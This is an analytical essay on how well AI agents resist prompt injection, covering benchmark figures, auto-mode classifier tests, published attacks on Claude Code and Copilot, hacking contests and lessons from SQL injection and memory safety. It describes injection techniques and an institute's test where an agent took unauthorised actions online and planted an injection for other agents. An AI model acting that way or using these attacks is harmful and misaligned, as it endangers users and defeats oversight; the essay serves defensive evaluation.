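In every comparison in the July card, attacks succeeded less often against Opus 5 than against Opus 4.8. With extended reasoning and no safeguards, the share of successful attempts fell from 7.03 to 0.56 per cent in coding, from 7.14 to 0.54 per cent in computer use and from 31.5 to 3.70 per cent in the browser. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the rate of success within 15 attempts fell from 5.5 to 2.0 per cent. Both models faced the same tests, so this is good evidence that Opus 5 resists those attacks better. On the September version of Gray Swan's benchmark, the rate within 15 attempts fell from 6.5 per cent for Fable 5 to 1.0 per cent for Fable 5.1.

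But most of these tests favour newer models. Gray Swan trained the original coding attacker against earlier Claude models and then used it unchanged on the latest ones. Anthropic said in September that its browser attacks came from testing Opus 4.7. An attack developed on an old model is likely to exploit that model's particular weaknesses, so it would probably do worse on a new model even if the new one had just as many weaknesses. The stronger version of Shade shows how large the difference can be.

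Progress has also been uneven. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 in the coding test. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark, but the model was among the weakest in the July browser test, where its attack success rate was about 30 times that of Sonnet 5.

The trend shows that attacks that worked on last year's models usually fail against current ones. Finding a replacement takes skill, time or computing power. This benefits users because a single public page can expose every agent that reads it to an attack, and attacks that take little effort are the easiest to spread. The trend doesn't establish a limit on what a new attack can achieve.

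### What OpenAI and Google publish

VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's original GPT-5 system card described more than 5,000 hours of testing by over 400 outside testers. These figures measure testing effort rather than resistance to attack. The later GPT-5.2 card included scores on injection benchmarks, but it didn't break them down by type of agent or show how attackers' success grew with repeated attempts.

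OpenAI gave more detail in August 2026, when it updated the system card for its GPT-5.6 models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded when carried out by GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find weaknesses. OpenAI calls an attack "direct" when a user tries to override higher-ranked instructions, which includes many attacks that other researchers call jailbreaks. Indirect attacks, hidden in material from a tool, succeeded far more often. The table compares the success rates of indirect attacks with the results Anthropic published in July from Gray Swan's benchmark.

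| Model | OpenAI's indirect tests, average | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The order is reversed in the two sets of results, so a customer choosing the safest of the three models would pick Luna on OpenAI's figures and Sol on Gray Swan's. The choice of test can therefore matter more than the differences between the models. One possible reason for the reversal is that Sol is the most capable of the three, and a less capable model may try to complete the attacker's task but fail. The tests also used different attacks and scenarios.

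Comparisons between companies are harder still. VentureBeat sets a robustness score of 0.963 for another company's model beside the 31.5 per cent attack success rate of Opus 4.8 in the browser, but neither number can be converted into the other. The score of 0.963 comes from known attacks on one type of agent, while the 31.5 per cent comes from 129 browser scenarios that Anthropic filled with attacks by professionals. The figures therefore don't show that the other model is more than eight times as safe, even though its score seems to mean that only 3.7 per cent of attacks worked.

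Google gives fewer figures with its new models. For Gemini 3, it claimed "increased resistance to prompt injections" and, according to VentureBeat, reported improvements over earlier models but no absolute success rates. Halving the success rate could mean a fall from 80 per cent to 40 or from 2 per cent to 1, so customers can't tell how much risk remains.

Google has instead published more about its methods. *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes several automated attackers. One rewrites its attacks using only the text of the model's replies, without seeing the probabilities behind them, as an outsider would have to. Google doesn't expect any single defence to solve the problem entirely. Google DeepMind (2025) similarly called protection against indirect injection "an ongoing process" and recommended testing with adaptive attacks. In its white paper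 on Gemini that year, Google applied such attacks to its own defences. A research paper like this explains a defence better than a single rate in a system card, but it doesn't show how well a later model resists attack.

Gray Swan's benchmark partly fills the gap. In the September version, the best model from another developer was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2 per cent within 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24 and 53 per cent. These results are not a reliable guide to newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, since even versions of the same model can differ widely.

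OpenAI warned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), when reporting alignment results, that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". This caveat applies equally to injection tests.

### What a system card leaves out

Even Anthropic's detailed cards leave outsiders with questions they can't answer:

- How did the testers choose the attacks? Gray Swan kept those that transferred well between models, but Anthropic doesn't give the threshold. It describes the browser attacks only as "high-quality".
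- Did the training resemble the test? Anthropic states that its models never saw the browser scenarios in training. It gives no such assurance in its descriptions of the coding and computer-use tests.
- Which safeguards did the other companies' models have? Anthropic doesn't know either, and says only that their public services may or may not include some.
- What do the safeguards cost? The injection results don't include how often auto mode blocks legitimate work.

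Some published figures are also hard to reconcile. In September Anthropic gave the success rate of a single attack on Fable 5 in Gray Swan's benchmark as 0.6 per cent. It then reported 1.13 per cent for requests that an older model answered and 1.43 per cent for those that Fable 5 answered itself. Both figures are above 0.6, so 0.6 can't be an average of them. The calculations may weight the scenarios differently, but Anthropic doesn't explain the discrepancy.

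Outsiders can't easily catch mistakes either. Gray Swan discovered that some results labelled "without thinking" in earlier cards came from models that could reason before acting. The July card gave Opus 5's computer-use rate without reasoning as 0.39 per cent. In September, with the correct setting and the blocking classifiers on, it was 3.57 per cent. Anthropic disclosed the error, but readers couldn't have detected it from the July card.

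Developers have reasons for withholding detail. Anthropic gave some when it asked one of its models to review the alignment section of the Opus 5 card. It didn't want to reveal competitively sensitive information, draw attention to ways of misusing the model, or publish claims it couldn't yet support. In the Fable 5.1 card, it added that it needs permission from outside partners to describe some of their findings. These reasons concern the alignment tests, but they would apply to injection too, since a published list of working attacks would help attackers. They are much weaker reasons for leaving out the number of attempts, the false alarm rate or the list of active safeguards, none of which would help anyone write an attack.

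Security concerns also limit what outside testers can measure. As its models have become more capable, Anthropic has started requiring external evaluators to leave the blocking classifiers on. On Gray Swan's benchmark, an older model answered 23 per cent of the requests meant for Fable 5.1, including about half of the coding requests. The testers could therefore measure the product that customers use, but no longer Fable 5.1 on its own.

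## What outside testers, contests and incidents show

In August 2026, two outsiders' results for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, seemed to contradict each other. Both concerned auto mode, in which a second model approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. On 7 August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that most individual and team plans would soon use this mode by default, and reported that an outside company's 720 prompt injection attempts had all failed. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that got Claude Code to run an attacker's program in three or four out of five trials, depending on the variant.

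### The test behind the zero

Anthropic had commissioned the test from Trajectory Labs, which used 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each one ten times. An attack succeeded if it would have caused irreversible harm, such as stolen data or a fraudulent payment. Anthropic doesn't say whether the 720 attempts cover one model or several, but its other percentages show that each model faced 720. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex, had attack success rates of 5.83 per cent with automatic review and 19.03 per cent without restrictions, which are 42 and 137 out of 720. The three Claude models in auto mode therefore withstood 2,160 attempts in total.

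Auto mode made little difference in this test. When Trajectory Labs turned the checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average. That fits two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode could hardly have stopped more than two or so. The testers had also developed the attacks on an older model, Opus 4.7, which gave the newer models an advantage.

The same announcement included more direct tests of the second model. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The second model missed 12 per cent of the attacks at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. In another experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for permission. Of these testers, 13.6 per cent refused the command, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of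 the same commands.

This last result is the best argument for auto mode, which only has to do better than a tired person clicking "approve". In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted this but pointed out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands still got through. He also wanted more independent confirmation on prompt injection.

### Whether Rehberger's attack was prompt injection

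Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, he paraphrased the reply as "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee." Anthropic's announcement had similarly warned that auto mode "does not eliminate risk". Still, Rehberger reported an embarrassing failure in a few runs, in which Claude detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

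Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, first treated the attack as prompt injection. Three days later he accepted a reader's objection that Claude had never followed an instruction from the attacker's website, and called it "a confused environment attack" instead. Commenters on Recursing's Hacker News thread of the same name had similar doubts. One compared the attack to a trojan (a harmful program disguised as something useful) tailored to Claude's habits. Another thought auto mode was irrelevant because a person could fall for the same trick. Someone else replied that auto mode matters because it leads people to think they don't need a sandbox.

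The objection is correct under the usual definition of prompt injection, and Rehberger's result doesn't contradict the zero. Crosley argues in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that this makes the problem worse, because a detector that looks for injected instructions has nothing to find. The distinction also matters little to the user, who ends up with an attacker's program on their computer either way.

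A less famous attack fits the definition better because it relied on hidden instructions. *0,00 Prozent im Test, 80 Prozent im Angriff* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a researcher known as veganmosfet published it on 12 August. Claude Code ran untrusted code in six of ten trials, and auto mode allowed it.

### How much zero successes can support

If every attempt independently has the same chance p of success, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5 per cent:

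p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

With n = 720, the bound is 0.42 per cent. So if all the attempts on one model were independent, a true success rate above about 0.4 per cent would be hard to reconcile with the result.

But the attempts came in groups of ten, and ten runs of the same scenario tend to have similar results. If the attack in each scenario either always worked or never did, the last nine runs would add no information. Only the 72 scenarios would then count, and the bound would rise to 4.1 per cent. The right figure is between the two bounds, probably closer to 4 per cent, because successful attacks tend to cluster in a few scenarios, as they did in Anthropic's own computer-use test of Opus 5. Testing three models on the same scenarios doesn't help, since it adds no new scenarios.

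Like Anthropic's browser scenarios, the 72 aren't a random sample of the attacks users will face. They included neither Rehberger's attack nor veganmosfet's, so both bounds hold only for attacks like those tested.

Rehberger tested three attack variants five times each. Two worked three times and one worked four times, which is the source of the widely repeated figure of "up to 80 per cent". With only five runs per variant, the 95 per cent confidence interval is 15 to 95 per cent for three successes and 28 to 99.5 per cent for four. One more failure would have lowered the 80 per cent figure to 60. Rehberger called the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive".

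Even so, the lowest of these figures is far above zero, so the attack clearly works. Five runs can't show how often Claude Code's users will meet such an attack, or how many other attacks would work as well. The 0 per cent is an average over many attacks written in advance, whereas the 80 per cent is the success rate of one attack that its author had already got to work.

### Six thousand emails and no leak

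The most encouraging result outside the companies came from a hobby project. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Fernando Irarrázaval (2026) describes giving an email address to an assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and held a file of secrets. Anyone could email the assistant and try to make it reveal the secrets. Its only special protection was about 15 lines of instructions, which told it never to reveal the file or run commands in response to anything in an email.

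In a contest described in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026), about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to get a secret from the assistant by email, and nobody succeeded. In the first three days, 1,600 senders sent 4,000 emails. Some posed as administrators or auditors, and some wrote in French, Spanish or Italian. The contest cost $500 in model use, and Google suspended the account because of the volume of emails.

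Firmer instructions had failed for Goodside in 2022, so this is a real change. Irarrázaval concluded that simple instructions work, but also suspected that the model was the main reason nobody succeeded. The contest can't separate the two explanations, because it didn't also test an assistant without the instructions or one with a weaker model.

If the 6,000 failed attacks were independent, the formula above would put the success rate below 0.05 per cent. But they all targeted one assistant with one secret and one set of instructions. This is a sample of one scenario, and it is little evidence about an assistant that pays bills or edits code. In Anthropic's own tests, attacks on the same model often succeeded when it was operating a computer through its screen.

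Irarrázaval also describes conditions that helped the defender. After a few hundred attacks, the assistant began to skip emails as likely injections, and he had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it noted in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. A real victim's assistant would get no such warning, because it would find one hostile message among many ordinary ones. The assistant also didn't answer every email, so attackers learned little that could improve their next attempt, and most tried something once and moved on. Irarrázaval thought a patient attacker with 20 exchanges would be more dangerous than someone sending 20 variations at once.

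### Contests with prizes

Other contests gave people more reason to persist. Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues organised one called HackAPrompt and analysed it in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023). More than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 attacks on three models of the time. They typed their attacks directly into ten small applications, such as a translation bot, and tried to make the model print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. The organisers had followed the best practice of the day and believed the applications were robust, but contestants solved nine of the ten within a few days. Nobody solved the last one, which accepted only emojis.

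These models are long out of date, but one result from the contest is still very useful. Contestants could practise before submitting anything, and 7.7 per cent of the 560,161 practice attempts worked, compared with 83.2 per cent of the 41,596 attacks submitted for a score. The models and tasks were the same, but people mostly submitted attacks that they had already seen succeed. Anyone who looked only at the submissions would have overestimated the success rate of an ordinary attempt by a factor of almost eleven.

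Contests for agents followed, including one that Gray Swan held in March and April 2025 with simulated tools and immediate feedback for the attackers. The report on it, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), warns that the attack success rate for OpenAI's o3 may be too high because the model was added late, after contestants had practised on the others.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a later Gray Swan contest that supplied attacks for the benchmark in Anthropic's system cards. In each of 41 scenarios, contestants controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a code comment. They had to make the agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, keep its final reply from showing any sign of it. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude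 Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The three contests differed greatly in how hard people tried:

| Contest | Participants | Attempts | Attempts per person | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, practice area | 2,800 | 560,161 | About 200 | 7.7% |
| Irarrázaval's email contest | About 2,000 | About 6,000 | About 3 | None |
| Gray Swan agent contest | 464 | 271,588 | About 585 | 3.2% |

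The goals differed, so the last column doesn't rank the systems. The attempts per person are more informative. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, successful automated searches typically took between 13 and 110 tries, while the average sender in the email contest stopped after three. The contest doesn't show whether an attacker with Gray Swan's time budget would have got the secret out of Irarrázaval's assistant.

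Success rates in the Gray Swan contest stayed roughly constant throughout, so there is no sign that contestants were running out of working attacks. A few skilled contestants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Dziemian and colleagues call their figures an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message, because contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers rarely have that information. But the figures are averages that include beginners' failed attempts, so an expert with the same information could do better.

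Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times since. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection, Gray Swan has also started a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on complete agent products. The earlier contests mostly used simulated settings, and a product may have safeguards or weaknesses that its model doesn't have by itself.

### What has happened outside the tests

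Contests show that attacks are possible, but not whether anyone uses them to cause harm. The clearest case of harm concerns Cline, a coding agent that developers install as a software package. According to Crosley, an attacker opened an issue, a fault report on the code-sharing site GitHub, and malware went out with Cline's next release. Everyone who installed that release was at risk. They hadn't given any hostile text to a model themselves, and being careful with their own assistants wouldn't have protected them.

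Researchers have also demonstrated attacks on real products. Willison, in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, describes a flaw that Håkon Måløy found in Microsoft's Copilot for Word. Hidden instructions in one document could make Copilot change the document a user was writing and copy the instructions into it, so that the new document could spread the attack. Microsoft had 144 days to respond before Måløy published the flaw in July 2026, and there was still no fix for the whole class of attack.

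In another demonstration, Ayush Paul got Claude's chat assistant to send out a user's name, home city and employer. The attack used a gap in an ordinary software rule about which web pages the assistant may open, and Anthropic closed the gap by tightening the rule. Anthropic paid no reward because, it said, its own staff had already found the problem. A system-level defence can fail too, but in this case the developer could identify the mistake and remove it.

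In one case the attacker was an AI agent rather than a person with patience and expertise. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of models that had internet access and lacked the usual safeguards. In 19 instances, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet. The most serious involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and planted a prompt injection there for other coding agents to read. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no harm.

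There is much less evidence of organised crime. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for indirect injection against AI agents, which shows intent but doesn't establish that there have been victims. The Daily Claude (2026), an independent newsletter, reported in August that a well-known website had served an injection to Claude Code, which recognised and refused it. So at least some attacks are already in circulation. These reports and OWASP's incident data aren't enough to estimate how many attacks there are or how often they work.

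### Why the public record is lopsided

A commenter on Recursing's thread was surprised that attacks like Rehberger's weren't more common outside research. Another replied, "Maybe it is used in the wild, but we just don't know." That is possible because a successful attack can be invisible to the user. In most of the 8,648 successful attacks in the Gray Swan contest, the final reply gave no sign of the attack. A company whose assistant leaked data this way might never find out, or might prefer not to announce it.

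Researchers' reports are biased in the opposite direction, because a working attack on a famous product usually makes a better article than a week of failed attempts. HackAPrompt is unusual because it kept the failures, and the gap between 7.7 and 83.2 per cent suggests how much this selection can distort a success rate. Irarrázaval's contest is another exception, though it got attention partly because the result was so surprising. Companies have their own reasons for choosing what to publish. A commissioned test with no successful attacks helps promote a product launch, and Anthropic would have had less reason to publish the comparison if the result had been bad. Nobody knows how large any of these biases is, so we can't assume they cancel out.

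Quiet periods can also make a known risk seem acceptable. Rehberger warns of this "normalization of deviance", a term that the sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had found damage to the seals of the booster rockets after earlier flights. Each time a shuttle came home safely, the damage seemed more acceptable, until a seal failed completely. Shuttles had flown 24 times before without losing a crew. By the formula for zero successes, that record is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12 per cent per flight.

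With AI agents, the equivalent is to grant more access every time nothing goes wrong. Anthropic's figures on its own users fit this pattern. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks off. About half of the active users of its command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. The figures don't show why. Some users may have concluded that the risk is small, and others may be tired of the prompts.

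Willison was referring to the same disaster when he predicted "a challenger disaster for coding agents security" for 2026, and wrote that he would dearly like to be wrong. If the year ends without one, that will be some evidence against frequent catastrophic attacks. It will be much weaker evidence about rare ones, or about what happens once criminals have better tools and agents have more access.

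### Products that change between tests

The auto mode dispute was partly out of date a week later. Trajectory Labs had tested version 2.1.205 of Claude Code in July, and on 1 September Anthropic released version 2.1.257, which narrowed the range of actions that auto mode approves by itself. Crosley points out that the release notes don't show whether this change would have stopped Rehberger's attack. Anthropic acknowledged that OpenAI had also updated the automatic review in Codex shortly before Anthropic published the comparison. A customer reading either company's result in December can't assume it still describes the product.

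Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, consider the difficulty of testing closed, changing models a general obstacle to progress. With older image classifiers, researchers could study one fixed model and knew how its developers had built it. Many important language models are closed, and companies update them without announcing it. An outsider tests a whole system, which may include filters before and after the model, and often can't tell which version it is. When somebody reports an attack, the company may block that attack. This protects users, but a repeat of the test will then show a success rate of zero even if the underlying weakness remains.

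A researcher who tries Paul's attack on Claude today will fail because Anthropic has removed the access it depended on. This repair blocks more than one wording of the attack. If Anthropic had instead trained Claude to recognise the text on Paul's web page, the repeated attack would also have failed, but an attacker might only have had to rewrite the page to get around the repair. An outside tester who only repeats the original attack may not be able to tell which repair Anthropic made.

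Outsiders can find weaknesses despite secrecy, as Rehberger and veganmosfet did within weeks of the announcement. Secrecy mainly prevents them from measuring a trend. To measure one, they would need both the old and new versions, which only the company can be sure of having. They would then have to run the same attacks on both, with the same safeguards, and develop new attacks against each with equal effort.

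Rando and colleagues also discuss views more optimistic than their own. One is that research looks harder only because it has moved from artificial problems, such as tiny changes to images, to real threats, and that messy results are to be expected when studying problems that matter. Another is that some attacks on language models should be easier to stop than attacks on image classifiers, because certain outputs, such as instructions for making explosives, are never acceptable. This may help with jailbreaks, but it helps little with prompt injection, where the same action can be right or wrong depending on who asked for it.

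Many companies take the more practical view that several imperfect safeguards together may make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues agree that such layers protect users, but object that they make a system harder to examine, and that obscurity has hidden serious flaws in other areas of security. In the auto mode test, for example, only the extra runs with the checks off showed how little auto mode had contributed.

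Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but they thought security against the best attack had barely changed by early 2025. The evidence since then is mixed. The email contest would probably have gone worse with an older model, but Gray Swan's newest attacking program still beat Opus 5 in every coding scenario. Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini, two of the paper's four authors, later contributed to Anthropic's auto mode announcement, so people who know these objections well can still consider such a safeguard worth having.

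One of the problems the paper describes has become less serious. In early 2025 few open models used tools well enough to serve as test subjects. By 2026 Peng and colleagues could test defences on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model that uses tools well. Anyone can keep a copy of such a model and repeat an experiment on the same version years later.

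## Gradual progress and single solutions in security

Attack success rates can fall for two reasons. Developers may be adding a complete fix to more systems, so that only those without it remain exposed. Or they may be improving an incomplete fix, which leaves every system exposed, though less than before. Older security problems include examples of both.

### The slow decline of SQL injection

SQL injection is the usual example of a problem with one solution. *Phrack*, a hackers' magazine, discussed the attack in 1998. David C puts its peak around 2010, when SQL had become a core part of many websites but few had dealt with the risk. Better defaults and programming methods became common only after a decade of break-ins and data leaks, and he now considers the attack rare in websites.

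That is about 20 years, even though a parameterised query reliably protects the values it handles. An unsafe program worked well for honest visitors, so its owner saw no reason to change it. Fixing it also meant finding and rewriting each unsafe query. Better defaults helped because a developer whose tools send values separately is protected without having to know about the attack.

SQL injection hasn't disappeared. In 2015 attackers used it to steal customers' data from TalkTalk, a large British telecoms company. In March 2024 the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, described the flaw as still prevalent after attackers exploited it in a file-transfer product, affecting thousands of organisations. This doesn't necessarily contradict David C, because a flaw can be rare among websites and still do great harm when it occurs in one widely used product.

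Repairing an unsafe query also protects it against attacks nobody has thought of yet, so the solution is decisive even if people take a long time to apply it.

### Memory corruption, one layer at a time

Memory corruption has a messier history. Languages such as C and C++ let a program write past the end of the space it reserved for some data. If the data comes from an attacker, the excess can overwrite values that control what the program does next. Engineers responded with a series of defences, each of which removed part of the problem:

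| Defence | What it does | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Stack protection | Puts a secret value near the address that the program will return to, and stops the program if the value changes | Errors elsewhere in memory, and attackers who learn the value |
| Non-executable memory | Stops the processor from running the contents of data areas as code | Attacks that reuse the program's own code |
| Address randomisation | Loads code and data at unpredictable addresses | Attackers who learn an address through another flaw |
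| Control-flow integrity | Checks that the program jumps only to permitted places | Attacks that use permitted jumps or change only data |
| Memory tagging | Checks that a memory address and the block it refers to carry the same tag | Errors where the two tags happen to match |
| Memory-safe languages | Prevent most of these errors when the code is compiled or run | Old code, and sections where programmers bypass some checks |

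Non-executable memory is the closest of these to what people want for language models. The processor itself blocks data from running as instructions, whatever the data contains. Attackers got around this by combining pieces of code already in the program, so they no longer had to supply their own instructions. A misled agent poses a similar problem when it uses only tools it has permission to use.

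David C gives memory tagging in Arm processors as an example of an enforced boundary. It is much firmer than a boundary that relies on a model's training, but Arm's tags have only 16 possible values, so a wrong address can still match by chance.

Google (2024) divides the older work on memory safety into three generations: fixing reported flaws, making flaws harder to exploit, and searching for flaws before attackers find them. Each made software safer but kept requiring money and effort. Fuzzing, which automatically feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to find flaws, has missed some even in extensively tested code. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, considers these layers essential but says they slowed down both software and programmers "while still providing insufficient assurance". Attackers could get past them by chaining several flaws together.

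### What changed in Android

Around 2019 the team behind Android, Google's phone operating system, began prioritizing memory-safe languages for new code. The percentages and counts below come from Google. ThreatDown, a security company, reported the counts for 2019 and 2022, and the 2024 count is an estimate for the full year.

| Year | Memory-safety flaws as a share of all Android vulnerabilities | Number of memory-safety flaws |
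|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 |
| 2022 | – | 85 |
| 2024 | 24% | 36 |
| 2025 | Below 20% | – |

The counts matter because the share of memory-safety flaws would also fall if other kinds of flaw became more common. If the counts and percentages cover the same reports, other flaws rose from about 70 in 2019 to 114 in 2024. If they had stayed at 70, the share in 2024 would have been 34 per cent instead of 24. Most of the drop in the share therefore came from the fall in memory-safety flaws.

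Google achieved this without rewriting most of its old code. Developers gradually find and repair the flaws in existing code. If a flaw lasts λ years on average and nobody adds new ones, the share that remains after t years is

e^(−t/λ)

Google used an average lifetime of 2.5 years for the flaws in a simulation. At that rate, 13.5 per cent of them remain after five years. Most flaws are in new or recently changed code, so writing new code in a different programming language had a large effect even while the old code stayed in use.

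Vander Stoep reports one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, the main safe replacement for C++ in Android. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. One flaw is a tiny sample, but if such flaws occur at random, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Rust reaches only about 1.1 per million. The Rust code is also newer, so some flaws may remain undiscovered, but there would have to be a great many to close the gap.

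Google caught the flaw before release. An older kind of defence would also have stopped an attacker from exploiting it, because Android's memory allocator put protected areas around the block of memory. Google therefore still uses layers of protection alongside the safer language.

Android's flaws declined gradually because a strong fix reached more of the code each year. Google points out that safe languages let developers state what a piece of code can and can't do, whereas earlier methods relied on past performance to predict future security. The falling success rates of attacks on language models are weaker evidence because they measure past performance against certain attacks. No training method yet lets a developer state that a general-purpose model can't obey an injected instruction.

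Models also don't become safer with age the way Android's code does. A repaired flaw in old code normally stays repaired, but further training can change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways.

### What a decisive solution needs

The repairs to databases, the telephone network and Android's new code all depended on a boundary that a machine enforces for every input. Somebody also had to be able to redesign the system with tradeoffs people would accept. Language models meet some of these conditions better than others.

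Inside the model, there is no boundary between instructions and data. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security and a contributor to OWASP, calls this an unsolved architectural problem in Poireault (2026), *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*. Schneier and Raghavan, quoted in Willison (2025), go further and argue that every proposed solution gives attackers new ways in, such as a second model that can itself be attacked. This criticism is fair for fixes that rely on another model, but too sweeping for ordinary software. The interpreter in CaMeL, for example, checks each action against a policy, and more persuasive wording in an email doesn't make that check easier to pass.

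Software can enforce limits on an agent's actions, but the developer has to choose the right limits. Fogel describes attacks in which a list of approved commands made the attacker's work easier, because the agent already had permission to run everything the attacker needed. In other cases, the agent's own output changed the limits of its sandbox. Willison gives the example of Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that could connect only to approved internet addresses. Researchers still got a user's files out through one of those addresses.

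Language models are easier to redesign than the websites that used SQL. Nobody could update the code of every such website, but a few companies train the leading models, run them on their own servers and can change them for all their customers. Anthropic, for example, released auto mode to the public in March 2026 and began making it the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August, less than five months later. In October it announced the same change for most Claude apps.

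This speed would be a great advantage if somebody found a decisive fix, but until then it only helps companies distribute partial ones. The companies also can't stop people from using old versions of open models they have downloaded, and the developer of each application decides what the agent can read and which tools it has.

For general-purpose agents, the hardest condition to meet is that a fix should take little away from users. A parameterised query takes nothing away from the person who types in a username. In Android, Rust even saved developers work. Vander Stoep reports that they had to undo medium and large changes about a quarter as often in Rust as in C++, and spent about 25 per cent less time reviewing Rust code. Strict limits on an agent, by contrast, often remove something the user wanted. CaMeL completes fewer tasks, and OpenAI's Lockdown Mode turns off several of ChatGPT's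 features. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, said it is "not meant for everyone".

The tradeoff may be small for a narrower application. The CV assistant needs to return a score, so it loses nothing if software prevents it from sending email. The tradeoff can also shrink over time. Vander Stoep writes that security improvements historically meant slower performance or delayed features, and that the move to Rust was an exception. Fewer tasks may fail under CaMeL as newer models plan better.

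### Why partial gains do not add up

Until there is a decisive solution, developers combine several partial ones. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic calls this a "Swiss cheese defense". Every layer has holes, but an attack succeeds only if it gets through every layer. How much an extra layer helps depends on whether it stops attacks that the others miss.

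Suppose one detector misses a share m₁ of attacks. The share that gets past both it and a second detector is

m₁ × P(second detector misses | first detector missed)

If each of two detectors misses 10 per cent of attacks and their mistakes are independent, 1 per cent of attacks get past both. If the same attacks fool both detectors, the figure is still 10 per cent. A developer who knows only each detector's miss rate can't tell which case applies.

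In Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with 1,053 human testers, the two made overlapping mistakes. The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, or about 5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent of the commands it blocked.

If the mistakes had been independent, people would have refused the same share of both groups, or about 16 of the 116. Adding a human reviewer would then have reduced the share of dangerous commands that got through from 11.0 to 9.5 per cent. Based on the actual results, it would have fallen only to 10.4 per cent. Some commands apparently looked harmless to both the reviewer and the model. The experiment didn't test prompt injection, but two language models might well make even more of the same mistakes than a person and a model. Auto mode uses one Claude model to check the actions of another, and Anthropic hasn't published how often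 the same injection misleads both.

Improving a single layer can also cause new mistakes. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode in response to Apollo Research's tests, Apollo tried it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of those it had previously missed, but it missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. Starting from a miss rate of 12 per cent, this gives

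(0.5 × 12%) + (0.02 × 88%) ≈ 7.8%

instead of the 6 per cent that halving would suggest. Anthropic reported 7 per cent, but that figure also includes the attacks Apollo had shared with it. The improvement was real, just smaller than the number of newly caught attacks implied.

More training doesn't always help either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. Zorz also warns that a larger collection of attacks may contain the same one many times. A company that counts the attacks it has found could overestimate how many different weaknesses it has dealt with.

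Attackers can also respond by trying more often. If they make N attempts and each has a probability p of success, the expected number of successes is N × p. If a defence reduces p from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent and attackers make ten times as many attempts, that number stays the same. They may not, since attempts cost money and may give them away, but a published success rate can't show whether they will.

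Developers may also use a security improvement to justify giving agents more to do. Claude Tag is an assistant in the workplace chat program Slack. Shihipar said that auto mode is what makes it work, and warned that such an assistant may read a feedback channel where outsiders can post. By July 2026 Anthropic's internal version was producing 65 per cent of the product engineering team's accepted code changes. Giving a safer model more to do may be reasonable, but the agent then reads more hostile text and has more valuable access, so users could face the same overall risk as before even if each attack is less likely to succeed.

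### Whether prompt injection can be solved

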